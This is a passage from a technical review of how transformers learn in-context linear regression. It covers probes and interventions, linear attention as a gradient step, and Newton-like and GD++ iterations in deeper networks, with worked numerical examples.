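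Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why the other methods scored as well as they did. The three intermediates are correlated because e^(AΔt) is a sum of powers of AΔt. The researchers generated artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone, then measured how well these activations encoded the other intermediates and how much of the activations' variance those intermediates explained. The scores were close to those for the real activations, so the evidence for the other methods could be a by-product of the matrix exponential. The researchers concluded that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, but did not rule out other methods alongside it.

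The conclusion is much weaker for the damped oscillator. The three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the activations, and the multistep method scored nearly as well as the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues suggested that the networks might be using a method outside their list. They had also shortened the time steps, which makes approximations more accurate. Damped motion also dies away, so later predictions need less precision. All their networks were small, and none of the data contained noise.

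### The matrix exponential as a regression solution

The matrix exponential is a closed-form solution. It gives the next state exactly, with one matrix multiplication, for a time step of any length. It is also a set of regression weights. Since every state satisfies zₙ₊₁ = Mzₙ with M = e^(AΔt), predicting the oscillator amounts to linear regression with the current state as input and the next state as output. OLS recovers the matrix from the earlier states:

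M = (Σ zₜ₊₁zₜᵀ)(Σ zₜzₜᵀ)⁻¹.

Without noise, three consecutive states are normally enough to determine e^(AΔt). A network could therefore arrive at this matrix without working out the frequency or the time step, or computing an exponential. As in the regression with one weight, the decoded intermediate comes at the end of the calculation, so the experiment provides evidence about which coefficients the networks apply to the current state, but not about how they obtain them.

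This would also explain a result that Kantamneni and colleagues found surprising. Transformers trained only on damped motion that oscillates could also predict motion damped too strongly to oscillate. The textbook formulas for x in the two cases look different, but zₙ₊₁ = Mzₙ holds in both, so a network that infers M from past states can predict either.

A network could even pass the intervention test while using another method. Without damping, the states also satisfy

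zₙ₊₁ = 2 cos θ · zₙ − zₙ₋₁.

In the example with ω₀ = 1 and a time step of 1, the first two states are (1, 0) and (0.540, −0.841). The rule gives 1.081 × (0.540, −0.841) − (1, 0) = (−0.416, −0.909), which is exactly the next state. This method needs only cos θ and the last two states. But cos θ is an entry of the matrix exponential, so writing a new e^(AΔt) into the activations would also change cos θ, and the prediction would change just as it would if the model used the matrix exponential. The artificial activations don't rule out this method, because Kantamneni and colleagues generated them only from the matrix exponential.

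Researchers could distinguish the two methods with a different intervention, changing ω₀ and Δt but keeping their product the same. This would keep cos θ fixed but change the other entries of the matrix, so the prediction should change if the network uses the whole matrix and stay the same if it uses only cos θ. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) examines a related possibility, that attention in a one-layer transformer acts as a delay embedding, which represents a system's state by several of its past values.

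### How interventions can mislead

The problem of rival methods extends beyond oscillators. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every place where an algorithm's intermediate values could be represented. They tested two incompatible algorithms on a network that computes whether exactly one of its two inputs is true, and both matched the network perfectly under intervention. A successful intervention therefore supports a method only against alternatives that would have failed the same test.

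The result also depends on how much freedom researchers have in matching activations to intermediates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. With such maps, language models with random parameters achieved perfect intervention scores on a language task. Reverse probes that are linear in the intermediate, or in w and w², are far more restrictive, so a successful intervention with them is stronger evidence that the network uses the intermediate.

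An intervention may also create an effect that the network does not normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose a layer has two activations, and its output depends only on the second. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0), so only the first activation distinguishes the prompts, and it has no effect on the output. A researcher then replaces B's component along the direction (1, 1)/√2 with A's. The components are 0.707 for A and −0.707 for B, so the intervention adds 1.414 times the direction, or (1, 1), to B's activations. The result is (0, 1), which changes the output, even though the layer normally gives the same output for both prompts.

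Copying all of A's activations into B would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing any partial intervention with this full copy. They examined distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a part of the activations that changes the output in the desired way when copied. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as the full copy. In their own experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of rewarding larger effects. Researchers still disagree about whether dormant pathways of the kind Makelov and colleagues described explain such results. Kantamneni and colleagues' reverse probes are less prone to this problem because they were trained to fit activations, not to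 produce a large effect.

A later paper, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), did compare its interventions with a full copy of the activations. It models the language model GPT-J's representation of a number as a helix, a straight line combined with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activations for one of its numbers with the helix's values for another, and measured how much this raised the score of the new sum's answer. The full copy raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a generic summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. The generic summary did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the helix is probably not the whole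 representation.

### When the probe causes the failure

An intervention can also fail because the probe has found the wrong direction in the activations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that this can happen when researchers fit a linear probe by OLS. Along each principal direction of the activations, a probe fitted to n examples has the weight

covariance with the target / (σ² + λ/n),

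where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for OLS. In a finite sample, even an unrelated direction has a small covariance with the target by chance, and OLS divides it by σ². With 8,000 examples and a target of variance 1, an unrelated direction with σ = 1 typically gets a weight of about 0.011, while one with σ = 0.01 gets about 1.1. A ridge penalty of 10,000 reduces these to about 0.005 and 0.00009.

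Emneby and colleagues tested this on the birth years of famous people in the language model Llama-2-7B. They took the activations for one person, replaced their value along the probe's direction with another person's, and measured how far the predicted decade was from the second person's. The OLS probe decoded the birth year best on the data used to fit it, with an error of 0.067 against 0.251 for ridge. But intervening along its direction left the prediction error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 that DAS achieved. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process, the OLS probe decoded better even on new data, but intervening along its direction still had almost no effect on the output.

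They chose λ by its effect under intervention and recommend that others do the same, though their theory does not guarantee that ridge regression will find the direction a network uses. The experiment is also evidence against treating explained variance as a sign that a network uses a direction. The best ridge direction in Llama-2-7B had a variance of 3.83 and put little weight on another direction whose variance was 25,570.

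Kantamneni and colleagues' reverse probes avoid the division by σ² because they predict the activations instead of taking them as inputs. For a single quantity, a reverse probe weights each direction in proportion to its covariance with that quantity, as ridge does when λ approaches infinity. In Llama-2-7B, interventions worked best at an intermediate λ. The choice of probe might therefore explain the failure in some of the 16 regression networks where changing w did not work.

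## One layer of linear attention, whose learned weights can be written as a formula

Researchers use probes and interventions because they usually cannot read an algorithm off a network's parameters. A network with a single layer of linear self-attention is an exception, because its whole calculation can be written on one line. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) compared the trained parameters of such a network with parameters constructed to perform one step of gradient descent, and found that they nearly matched. Theorists then derived a formula for the parameters that training should find.

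### Turning a gradient step into attention

A gradient step from zero weights gives a multiple of the moment vector, ηXᵀy, where η is the step size. The prediction for a new input is therefore

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀx_query).

Each term multiplies an example's output by the inner product of its input with the new input. Linear attention has the same structure, since it multiplies each position's value by the inner product of that position's key with the query. Von Oswald and colleagues put each x and its y together in one position, with a zero for the unknown y, and chose the parameters as follows:

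- The key and query matrices keep x and erase y, so the score for example i is xᵢᵀx_query.
- The value matrix erases x and turns y into −y.
- The output projection multiplies the sum by the step size.

For the three-point example and a new input of 4, the scores are 4, 8 and 12. Multiplying each score by its output (2, 3 and 5) and adding the results gives 92. Multiplying 92 by a step size of 1/14 gives 6.571, the OLS prediction, and a step size of 0.05 gives 4.6.

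Because of the minus sign in the value matrix, the same layer can update the examples by subtracting the new model's prediction from each y. With a step size of 0.05, the outputs 2, 3 and 5 become 0.85, 0.7 and 1.55. These are the errors left after the step, and a second layer could use them to take another step. At the query position, y starts at zero, so the layer produces the negative of the prediction, and the network flips the sign at the end.

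This construction is much simpler than the one by Akyürek and colleagues because attention without the softmax multiplies numbers exactly, so it needs no feed-forward network to approximate the products.

### How closely training reproduced the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer on noiseless problems with 10 inputs and 10 examples. They drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and the regression weights from a standard Gaussian. Each training step used 2,048 new problems. For comparison, they built a second layer from the construction and tuned its only free parameter, the step size, on 10,000 problems.

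On 10,000 further problems, they compared the layers' predictions and the regression weights that each layer implicitly applied to the new input. They reported "excellent agreement" over a wide range of settings. When they enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, the errors of both layers rose rapidly and by the same amount, whereas input scale does not affect OLS on noiseless data.

The parameters provide stronger evidence. The layer's output depends only on the product of the key and query matrices and the product of the projection and value matrices. Doubling one product and halving the other doesn't change the output. After the researchers corrected for this scale factor, the trained matrices matched the construction, and a layer with the average of the trained and constructed parameters had the same loss as either. Averaging the parameters of two networks that work differently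 would normally produce a higher loss.

The match also depended on the amount of training data. When von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer on a fixed set of 128 problems, it did not align with gradient descent, but with several thousand problems it aligned almost perfectly.

The trained layer closely matches a gradient step, but it is much less accurate than OLS. Ten noiseless examples determine ten weights, so OLS would make no error on these problems. Averaged over prompts, the diagonal entries of XᵀX are 10/3 and those of its square are 22, so the best single gradient step leaves a fraction 1 − (10/3)²/22 = 0.495 of the variance unexplained. The trained layer had learned this step, so it also missed about half of the variance.

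### The formula for the learned matrix

A single step size suits inputs that all have the same variance. For other inputs, the layer can do better by multiplying the moment vector by a matrix A, which acts as a preconditioner. If m = Xᵀy/n is the moment vector divided by the number of examples, the prediction is x_queryᵀAm, and training has to find the A that brings Am closest on average to the true weights w.

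This is another least-squares problem, in which each training prompt supplies one example, with m as the input and w as the output. Its solution is the OLS formula with averages over prompts in place of sums:

A = E[wmᵀ] (E[mmᵀ])⁻¹.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix C, the weights are standard Gaussian, and there is no noise. The first average is then C and the second is (1 + 1/n)C² + (tr C/n)C, where tr C is the sum of the inputs' variances. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives

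A = [(1 + 1/n)C + (tr C/n)I]⁻¹.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* proved that no other setting of the layer's parameters achieves a lower training loss. For two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 1, and prompts of 10 examples, A has the diagonal entries 0.204 and 0.625. As the prompts get longer, these approach 0.25 and 1, the diagonal entries of C⁻¹. The trace term shrinks the layer's predictions more when the prompt has fewer examples, much as a ridge penalty does.

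Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, added noise of variance σ². For d standard Gaussian inputs, their formula gives a best step size of 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²), which multiplies Xᵀy. They also found that the best layer still performs one gradient step on a linear regression when the outputs come from a random nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights.

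That result weakens a popular reading of the experiments, that transformers have a general tendency to learn gradient descent. If the layer learns a gradient step even when the task isn't linear, then finding one is better evidence of what the layer can express than of such a tendency. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that a single layer can equally be described as kernel smoothing, which weights each known output by how similar its input is to the new input, then adds up the results. They argued that gradient descent becomes the better description when there are several layers.

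### How training reaches the formula

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proved that training reaches the lowest loss, which the formula alone doesn't guarantee. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited training prompts. It also requires the parameters to start small, in a particular arrangement that keeps the key–query part and the projection–value part balanced in size throughout training.

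With one input, the learning curve also has a closed form. The layer's multiplier p is the product of two parameters, one from each part, and the gradient for each is proportional to the other. If they start equal, p follows

dp/dt = 2p(b − cp),

where b and c are positive constants and b/c is the multiplier in the formula. The solution is an S-shaped logistic curve. Learning is slow while p is small, then accelerates, and levels off at b/c. A tenfold smaller starting value lengthens the initial plateau by a fixed amount of time.

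This probably explains why, from some random starting points, von Oswald and colleagues saw the loss hardly move for a long time and then drop suddenly to that of gradient descent. Adding a second attention head removed these delays.

### Why one layer cannot solve every prompt

Written in terms of Xᵀy, a layer trained on prompts of n examples applies

[(n + 1)C + (tr C)I]⁻¹Xᵀy

to a prompt of that length. This resembles the ridge formula, (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, but ridge inverts a matrix calculated from the prompt, while C describes the training distribution and is the same for every prompt. The closed form belongs to the layer's parameters. On the prompt itself, the layer only multiplies the moment vector by a constant matrix.

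With one input and three examples, the multiplier is 1/(5C). A layer trained on inputs with a variance of 2.8 would learn 1/14, which is the multiplier that gives the OLS weight in the three-point example. If the inputs are doubled to 2, 4 and 6 and the outputs stay the same, the layer no longer matches OLS. Now XᵀX = 56 and Xᵀy = 46, so the OLS weight is 46/56 = 0.821, but the layer still multiplies by 1/14 and returns 46/14 = 3.29. For a new input of 8, OLS still predicts 6.571, while the layer predicts 26.3.

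Adding examples to the test prompt doesn't solve the problem either. According to the formula in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, a layer trained with 20 standard Gaussian input variables and 20 noiseless examples applies weights that approach 1/2.05, or 49%, of the true ones as the test prompt grows. OLS recovers the true weights once it has 20 examples.

No choice of parameters would make the layer compute ridge regression. For a prompt with scalar inputs, one example (x, 1) and a new input of 1, ridge predicts x/(x² + λ), which rises and then falls towards zero as x grows. Linear attention uses the example once in the key and once in the value, so its prediction always has the form a + bx + cx². An expression of this form approaches zero for large x only if it is zero everywhere. Using several heads doesn't change this, because the sum of their outputs has the same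 form. The argument also rules out OLS, which predicts 1/x. Mahankali and colleagues made the same point about their layer, which can produce only linear or quadratic functions of the example inputs, whereas ridge needs an inverse.

### Two claims that the layer performs exact regression

*Bigger is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) nevertheless states that an optimally trained layer of linear attention performs exactly ridge regression. According to the paper's lemma, which covers layers with several heads, the layer's prediction equals the ridge prediction with the Bayes-optimal λ for any set of examples. This would be genuine in-context ridge regression, because the layer's parameters would be the same for every dataset, but the quadratic argument shows that it is impossible.

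In the proof sketch, the lemma is presented as a direct application of the two 2023 papers that derived the matrix A. But those papers prove that the matrix is constant, which contradicts the lemma. The confusion may arise because the two predictors are close on some prompts. With standard Gaussian inputs and many examples, XᵀX is approximately nI, so dividing by a constant near n gives nearly the same answer as ridge. Even then, the agreement improves slowly as n grows. With 8 inputs and 80 noiseless examples, the best layer leaves 9/89, or 10%, of the variance unexplained, while OLS leaves none.

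Zhang and colleagues then use the ridge predictor to bound how much a shift in the regression weights can increase the error, so the mistake affects their main theorem. They report checking key derivations with the proof assistant Lean 4, but that check covered the theorem and its corollaries, which come after the lemma.

*Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer* (Tan and Zhao, 2026) makes a similar claim in its title, but its algebra is correct and the problem is how to interpret the result. Tan and Zhao prove that for any dataset X and y, some setting of a linear transformer's parameters outputs the OLS predictions. The proof sets the key, query and value matrices to a matrix L with LLᵀ = (XᵀX/n)⁻¹, and the final output weights to P = LᵀXᵀy/n, so all of these weights depend on the dataset being solved.

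In the three-point example, L is 0.463 and P is 3.549. Their product is 1.643, the OLS weight, so the parameters contain the answer before the layer receives any input. The attention step multiplies by L²XᵀX/n, which equals 1 for this dataset. The layer's input contains only X, so doubling the dataset's outputs from 2, 3 and 5 to 4, 6 and 10 would double the OLS weight but leave the layer's predictions unchanged.

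Tan and Zhao also tested whether training finds this solution. They used a single dataset of 500 points from y = 2x plus a little noise, tied the three attention matrices to one trainable number L, and calculated P from L and the data. L converged to (XᵀX/n)^(−1/2), as the theorem requires. The design made this almost inevitable, because the layer's regression weight is L⁴ times a constant, and the squared error is lowest where that weight equals the OLS weight. The experiment shows that gradient descent can fit one number to one dataset, but it doesn't test whether a transformer can solve a new regression problem from its prompt.

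For new datasets, Tan and Zhao use a different formula, which takes in the new outputs but keeps LLᵀ from the old data. This is a gradient step with a fixed preconditioner. They derive that its predictions are distorted whenever the new inputs have a different covariance. For the doubled example, the formula gives the same 3.29 as before. Their analysis therefore agrees with the 2023 theory and not with the broader claim in their paper's title.

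### Softmax attention

Standard transformers apply a softmax to the scores, which turns the sum over examples into a weighted average. If the scores sᵢ are small, the weight on example i is approximately (1 + sᵢ − s̄)/n, where s̄ is the average score. A head that reads out y then returns the average y plus a small correction, and only the correction depends on the new input.

A second head can remove the average output. In the three-point example with a new input of 4, suppose one head uses the scores 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and another uses their negatives. The first returns 3.373 and the second 3.293, both close to the average output of 3.333. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.080, which is proportional to Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ, the moment vector with the average input subtracted. This moment vector is 3 in the example, compared with 23 when the average input is not subtracted. The two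 are close when the inputs average close to zero, as they do in most of the experiments.

Von Oswald and colleagues found this cancellation in trained networks. One softmax head could not match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, but not as close as linear attention. The off-diagonal parts of the two heads' key–query matrices almost cancelled, leaving the nearly diagonal matrix of the construction. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) extends the theory to the training of multi-head softmax attention. It treats the network as a sum of kernel regressors, each of which averages the known outputs with weights that depend on the new input.

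Softmax attention also divides, but by a different quantity than ridge regression does. If the query position attends only to the examples and the prompt contains just one example, the softmax gives that example a weight of 1 whatever its input. The prediction is then a fixed linear function of x₁ and y₁ and does not depend on the new input, so a single softmax layer cannot perform ridge regression on every prompt either.

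Other results depend on the format of the prompt. The construction needs each x and its y in the same position, but Garg and colleagues put them in separate positions. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on such prompts, and it matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the network's performance improved, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next position, which suggests that this layer was copying each y to its x. They could not train the network with linear attention in the first layer, so they used a softmax there.

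They also tried layer normalisation before a linear attention layer. The resulting predictions were worse than those of a gradient step on problems like those in training, but better on much larger inputs, where a fixed multiplier fails.

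## Deep transformers: gradient descent or Newton's method

A single layer of linear attention multiplies the moment vector by a matrix fixed in training, so it cannot adjust to the prompt's moment matrix. A deeper network can make this adjustment because each layer works on the previous layer's output. With enough layers, it can approximate the inverse in the ridge formula using only multiplication and addition.

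Two iterative methods do this. Let S be the matrix that the formula inverts, which is XᵀX for OLS and XᵀX + λI for ridge. Gradient descent improves the weights directly:

w ← w − η(Sw − Xᵀy).

The Newton iteration improves an estimate M of the inverse, then multiplies it by the moment vector:

M ← 2M − MSM, with w = MXᵀy.

This rule comes from Newton's method for solving equations. If S is a single number, its inverse is the value of M that solves 1/M − S = 0. Each step of Newton's method follows the tangent of the left-hand side to zero. The divisions cancel, so the next estimate is 2M − SM². Günther Schulz published the matrix version in 1933.

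In the three-point example, S is 14 and the moment vector is 23, so the OLS weight is 23/14 ≈ 1.643. In the table, gradient descent uses a step size of 0.05, and Newton's method uses 0.05 as its first estimate of 1/14.

| Steps or iterations | Gradient descent: weight | Newton: estimate of 1/14 | Newton: weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.150 |
| 1 | 1.150 | 0.065 | 1.495 |
| 2 | 1.495 | 0.07085 | 1.630 |
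| 3 | 1.599 | 0.07142 | 1.643 |

Each gradient step leaves 30% of the remaining error, because 1 − 0.05 × 14 = 0.3. Each Newton iteration squares the remaining fraction, which falls from 0.3 to 0.09, then 0.0081, then 0.00007. Gradient descent reaches the same values, but it takes four steps to get to 1.630 and eight to get to 1.643.

### Why the two methods pass through the same answers

The agreement is exact and holds for any number of inputs. Let w* be the OLS or ridge solution, so that Sw* = Xᵀy. Substituting this into the gradient update gives

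w − w* ← (I − ηS)(w − w*).

Starting from zero, the weights after t steps are therefore [I − (I − ηS)ᵗ]w*.

For Newton, the matrix to follow is I − MS, which is zero when M is the exact inverse. One iteration turns it into

I − (2M − MSM)S = (I − MS)².

If M starts as ηI, this matrix starts as I − ηS, and k squarings raise it to the power 2ᵏ. The Newton weights are MXᵀy = MSw*, which equals

[I − (I − ηS)^(2ᵏ)]w*.

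Gradient descent started from zero gives exactly these weights after 2ᵏ steps, so it makes the same predictions as k Newton iterations started from ηI, for every prompt and every new input. A layer that predicts with a weight of 1.630 could have completed two Newton iterations or four gradient steps. We can tell the methods apart only by their rate of progress from layer to layer.

The rates differ most on ill-conditioned data. Each eigenvalue of S measures how much information the examples carry in one principal direction, and the condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. With η equal to one over the largest eigenvalue, t gradient steps leave a fraction (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ of the error in the worst direction. For κ = 100, reducing that fraction below 1% takes 459 gradient steps but only nine Newton iterations. The number of steps grows in proportion to κ for gradient descent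 and log κ for Newton's method. Methods that converge like Newton's are called second-order because they use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

### Building the methods from attention layers

The ridge construction in *Transformers as Statisticians* uses gradient descent, with one attention layer per step and at most three heads per layer. To come within ε of the ridge prediction, it needs

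2κ log(B/2ε) + 1

layers, rounded up, where B is a bound on the size of the inputs times the size of the weights. For κ = 100 and an error of 1% of B, that makes 784 layers. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for well-conditioned problems. The ridge penalty helps, because it adds λ to every eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues range from 0.01 to 1, a penalty of 0.1 lowers κ from 100 to 10.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Their construction avoids storing the whole matrix M at one position. The position of example t holds only xₜ and the product Mxₜ, which makes 2d numbers for d inputs. An attention layer uses xₜ as the query and each Mxⱼ as both key and value, and so computes

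Σ Mxⱼ(Mxⱼ)ᵀxₜ = MSMxₜ,

because S is the sum of the products xⱼxⱼᵀ. The layer subtracts half of this from Mxₜ, and the feed-forward network doubles the result. The position then holds (2M − MSM)xₜ, which is the next Newton iterate applied to xₜ. Three layers at the start set M to αS for a small constant α, and five layers at the end bring in the outputs and the new input.

With 20 inputs, this takes 40 numbers per position, compared with 210 for the distinct entries of the moment matrix. Fu and colleagues trained networks of different widths on such problems and found that those with 32 activations per position could match OLS, while narrower ones could not. Trained networks, like the construction, seem to need space proportional to d. However, the narrowest successful network was too narrow for the construction as written.

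*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that linear attention alone can perform a Newton iteration in two layers, whereas an earlier construction needed 13. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* shows that attention isn't essential by building the same iteration from reading, linear maps and entry-by-entry multiplication. Its construction first copies all the data and the current M to one position.

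### Matching layers to iterations

To find out which method training produces, Fu and colleagues trained a standard softmax transformer with 12 layers and 8 heads on Garg and colleagues' task, with up to 40 examples in each prompt. Because such a network makes a prediction only after its last layer, they froze it and retrained the final linear map separately on each layer's activations to predict y. The first two layers gave no useful predictions, but from layer 3 onwards the predictions improved with depth. When they did the same with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a prompt one item at a time, the first layer's predictions were as good as the last layer's.

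They then compared each layer with each number of iterations of an algorithm. For every prompt, they listed the network's prediction errors after one example, two examples and so on, and did the same for the algorithm. They measured the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other, and averaged it over prompts. They matched each layer to the number of iterations with the highest average similarity.

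Layer 3 matched 2 Newton iterations, layer 4 matched 5, layer 5 matched 8, layer 7 matched 14 and layer 9 matched 20. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The matches then levelled off at about 21 iterations, because both the network and the algorithm had nearly converged to OLS. Fu and colleagues also tested gradient descent at intervals of 50 steps, and it matched layer 6 after about 50 steps and layer 9 after about 900. They concluded that the network converges at a second-order rate, exponentially faster than gradient descent.

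In a harder test, half the principal directions had a variance of 100 and the other half had a variance of 1. The directions changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for them. The last layers still matched about 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. Twelve layers cannot carry out 2,000 ordinary gradient steps in sequence, so the result is strong evidence against the hypothesis that each layer performs one such step.

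The similarity scores are much less informative than the step counts. For the last layer on the ill-conditioned prompts, the score was 0.988 for Newton and 0.986 for gradient descent after 3,000 steps. Such close scores are expected, since both methods end at the same solution.

### Other explanations for the same rate

The exponential trend against gradient descent adds little evidence for Newton's method, because any network that matched Newton linearly would show roughly the same trend. Fu and colleagues started Newton from αS instead of ηI. By the same proof as before, k iterations then equal 2ᵏ gradient steps on a different objective, ‖Sw − Xᵀy‖². Its curvature has the squares of the original eigenvalues, which squares the condition number, so k iterations make about as much progress as 2^(k/2) ordinary gradient steps. That is 32 steps for 10 iterations and 1,024 for 20. Fu and colleagues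 found that layers 6 and 9, which correspond to 10 and 20 Newton iterations, matched about 50 and 900 gradient steps.

BFGS, which builds an estimate of the inverse from successive gradients, also matched the network linearly, from layer 6 to layer 11. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, rather than Newton's method specifically. Conjugate gradient and limited-memory BFGS, which use less information about the curvature, converged more slowly than the network.

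Giannou and colleagues describe a whole family of faster iterations. The version of order n raises the remaining error to the nth power instead of squaring it. The cubic one,

M ← M(3I − 3SM + (SM)²),

takes 0.05 to 0.0695 in the three-point example and so reaches in one iteration the weight of 1.599 that takes three gradient steps. An iteration of order 8 would do the work of three Newton iterations. In their own experiments, trained transformers seemed to do better than Newton in the early layers.

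The trained network cannot be running the construction with k + 8 layers. Its twelve layers would allow only four iterations, but its final predictions match those from about 21 iterations. The construction also lets every position attend to all the examples, so all positions share the same M. In the trained network, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so position j could at best hold an M based on the first j examples, and the sum over positions would no longer equal MSMxₜ.

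The improving predictions are evidence that the trained network doesn't use this construction. In the construction, the position of the new input holds only x and Mx until the last five layers. Neither depends on the example outputs, so no linear map could extract a useful prediction from the middle layers. Yet Fu and colleagues read increasingly accurate predictions from layer 3 onwards. Their network apparently keeps a running prediction and refines it, as gradient descent does, but much faster.

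The experiments compare outputs, and the retrained maps add some uncertainty because each finds the best linear prediction available at its layer, which the network may not use. Fu and colleagues did not probe for or intervene on M or the products Mxₜ. Probing for Mxₜ would have been a direct test, because the construction specifies its value and position at every iteration.

### GD++: gradient descent that rewrites the inputs

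One candidate does keep a running prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues had found that networks with several layers of linear attention learn a variant of gradient descent, which they called GD++. Each layer takes a gradient step, as a single layer does, and replaces each y with the error that is left. But it also changes the inputs, including the new one:

x ← (I − γS)x.

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. The next layer calculates S from the changed inputs, so its eigenvalues are closer together and its gradient step works better. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10 and 1, and each layer sets γ to 1/(3λ), where λ is the current largest eigenvalue. Over five layers, the condition number falls from 10 to 4.8, 2.4, 1.5, 1.09 and 1.005. Once it is close to 1, a single gradient step with a suitable step size almost solves the problem in every direction.

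For some time, theorists could not prove that GD++ converges quickly. In 2024, Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues, in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, a paper mainly about prompts with varying noise, proved that it is a second-order method. With suitable settings, the number of layers it needs for a relative error of ε grows only as

log κ + log log(1/ε),

the same rate as for Newton. The first term covers the layers that bring the eigenvalues together. The second is tiny, because once they are close, each layer roughly squares the remaining difference. In the example, the last three condition numbers exceed 1 by 0.46, 0.09 and 0.005.

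Vladymyrov and colleagues offer the theorem as a plausible explanation for the results of Fu and colleagues, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. With the γ used in the example, a layer of GD++ multiplies a small eigenvalue, relative to the largest, by up to 2.25. A Newton iteration started from αS extends the range of eigenvalues it can handle by a factor of √2, or 1.41. One layer of GD++ is therefore equivalent to about 2.3 such iterations, and can be equivalent to more with a larger γ. If a network ran one step of GD++ per layer, the number of Newton iterations it matched would grow linearly with depth, at close to the observed three per layer, without the network estimating an inverse.

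### The update rule in trained weights

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) looked for the algorithm in the parameters. They trained linear-attention networks to fill in the missing block of a matrix. This task amounts to regression, since the visible blocks hold the example inputs, the example outputs and the new inputs, and the missing block holds the new outputs. Each matrix had 18 examples, each with 18 input values and two output values, plus two new inputs. The condition number was around 1,000, and half of the matrices included noise.

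The researchers then simplified the trained network. They cut the number of heads per layer from eight to one, set small parameters to zero and rounded the rest to a few shared values, checking that the error hardly changed. What remained were nearly diagonal matrices that depended on three numbers per layer. Multiplying them out gives, for a single output,

X ← X(I − aS) and y ← y − cXXᵀy,

with the matching changes to the new input and the prediction. For single outputs this is GD++.

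To check the rule, Lutz and colleagues ran it alongside the network and compared all the activations, not only the predictions. The mean squared difference per entry was at most 0.0005 in each of the four layers, compared with a variance of about 0.1 for the entries of the original matrices. Networks with narrower attention, or with the data divided among several heads, followed versions of the same rule.

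This is much more direct evidence than a match between convergence rates, because it covers the parameters and the intermediate quantities. It also shows that these networks contain a rewritten copy of the inputs, whose eigenvalues move closer together from layer to layer, rather than the Newton iteration's estimate M of the inverse.

Lutz and colleagues nevertheless consider the rule closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent, and they renamed it EAGLE. It evens out the eigenvalues in a way that resembles the Newton–Schulz iteration. They also object that gradient descent implies a search for weights, which the network never represents. Von Oswald and colleagues had interpreted the same equations as gradient descent with a preconditioner. No experiment on the network could settle the disagreement, because both groups agree on what the network computes.

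The evidence for this result is limited in two ways. First, these networks have no softmax, feed-forward layers or layer normalisation, so we can't infer from them what Fu and colleagues' transformer does. Second, Lutz and colleagues' proof of second-order convergence doesn't cover the values the network learned. With a = p/s and c = q/s, where s is the largest eigenvalue of S, the proof uses p = 1/3 and q = 1, but the trained values were about 1 and 1.9. With the trained values, if a prompt's largest eigenvalue equalled s, the first layer would overshoot by 90% along the corresponding eigenvector and reduce the inputs in that direction to zero, so no later layer could correct the prediction.

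In practice this does not affect most prompts, because the network uses a constant close to the largest value of s in a batch of training prompts instead of calculating s from each prompt. The algorithm that Lutz and colleagues extracted and tested for speed divides by the norm of each problem's matrix, which linear attention cannot do.

All these iterations depend on such a constant. When the inputs in the three-point example are doubled, the OLS weight is 0.821, but the Newton iteration started from 0.05 gives 2.30, −1.84 and −7.80, moving further from that weight each time. Repeated multiplication can therefore replace division only when the network's parameters already suit the scale of the inputs. Layer normalisation can perform an actual division, and Giannou and colleagues report that regression networks trained with and without it differ significantly in performance.

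## A two-layer transformer that divides by using layer normalisation

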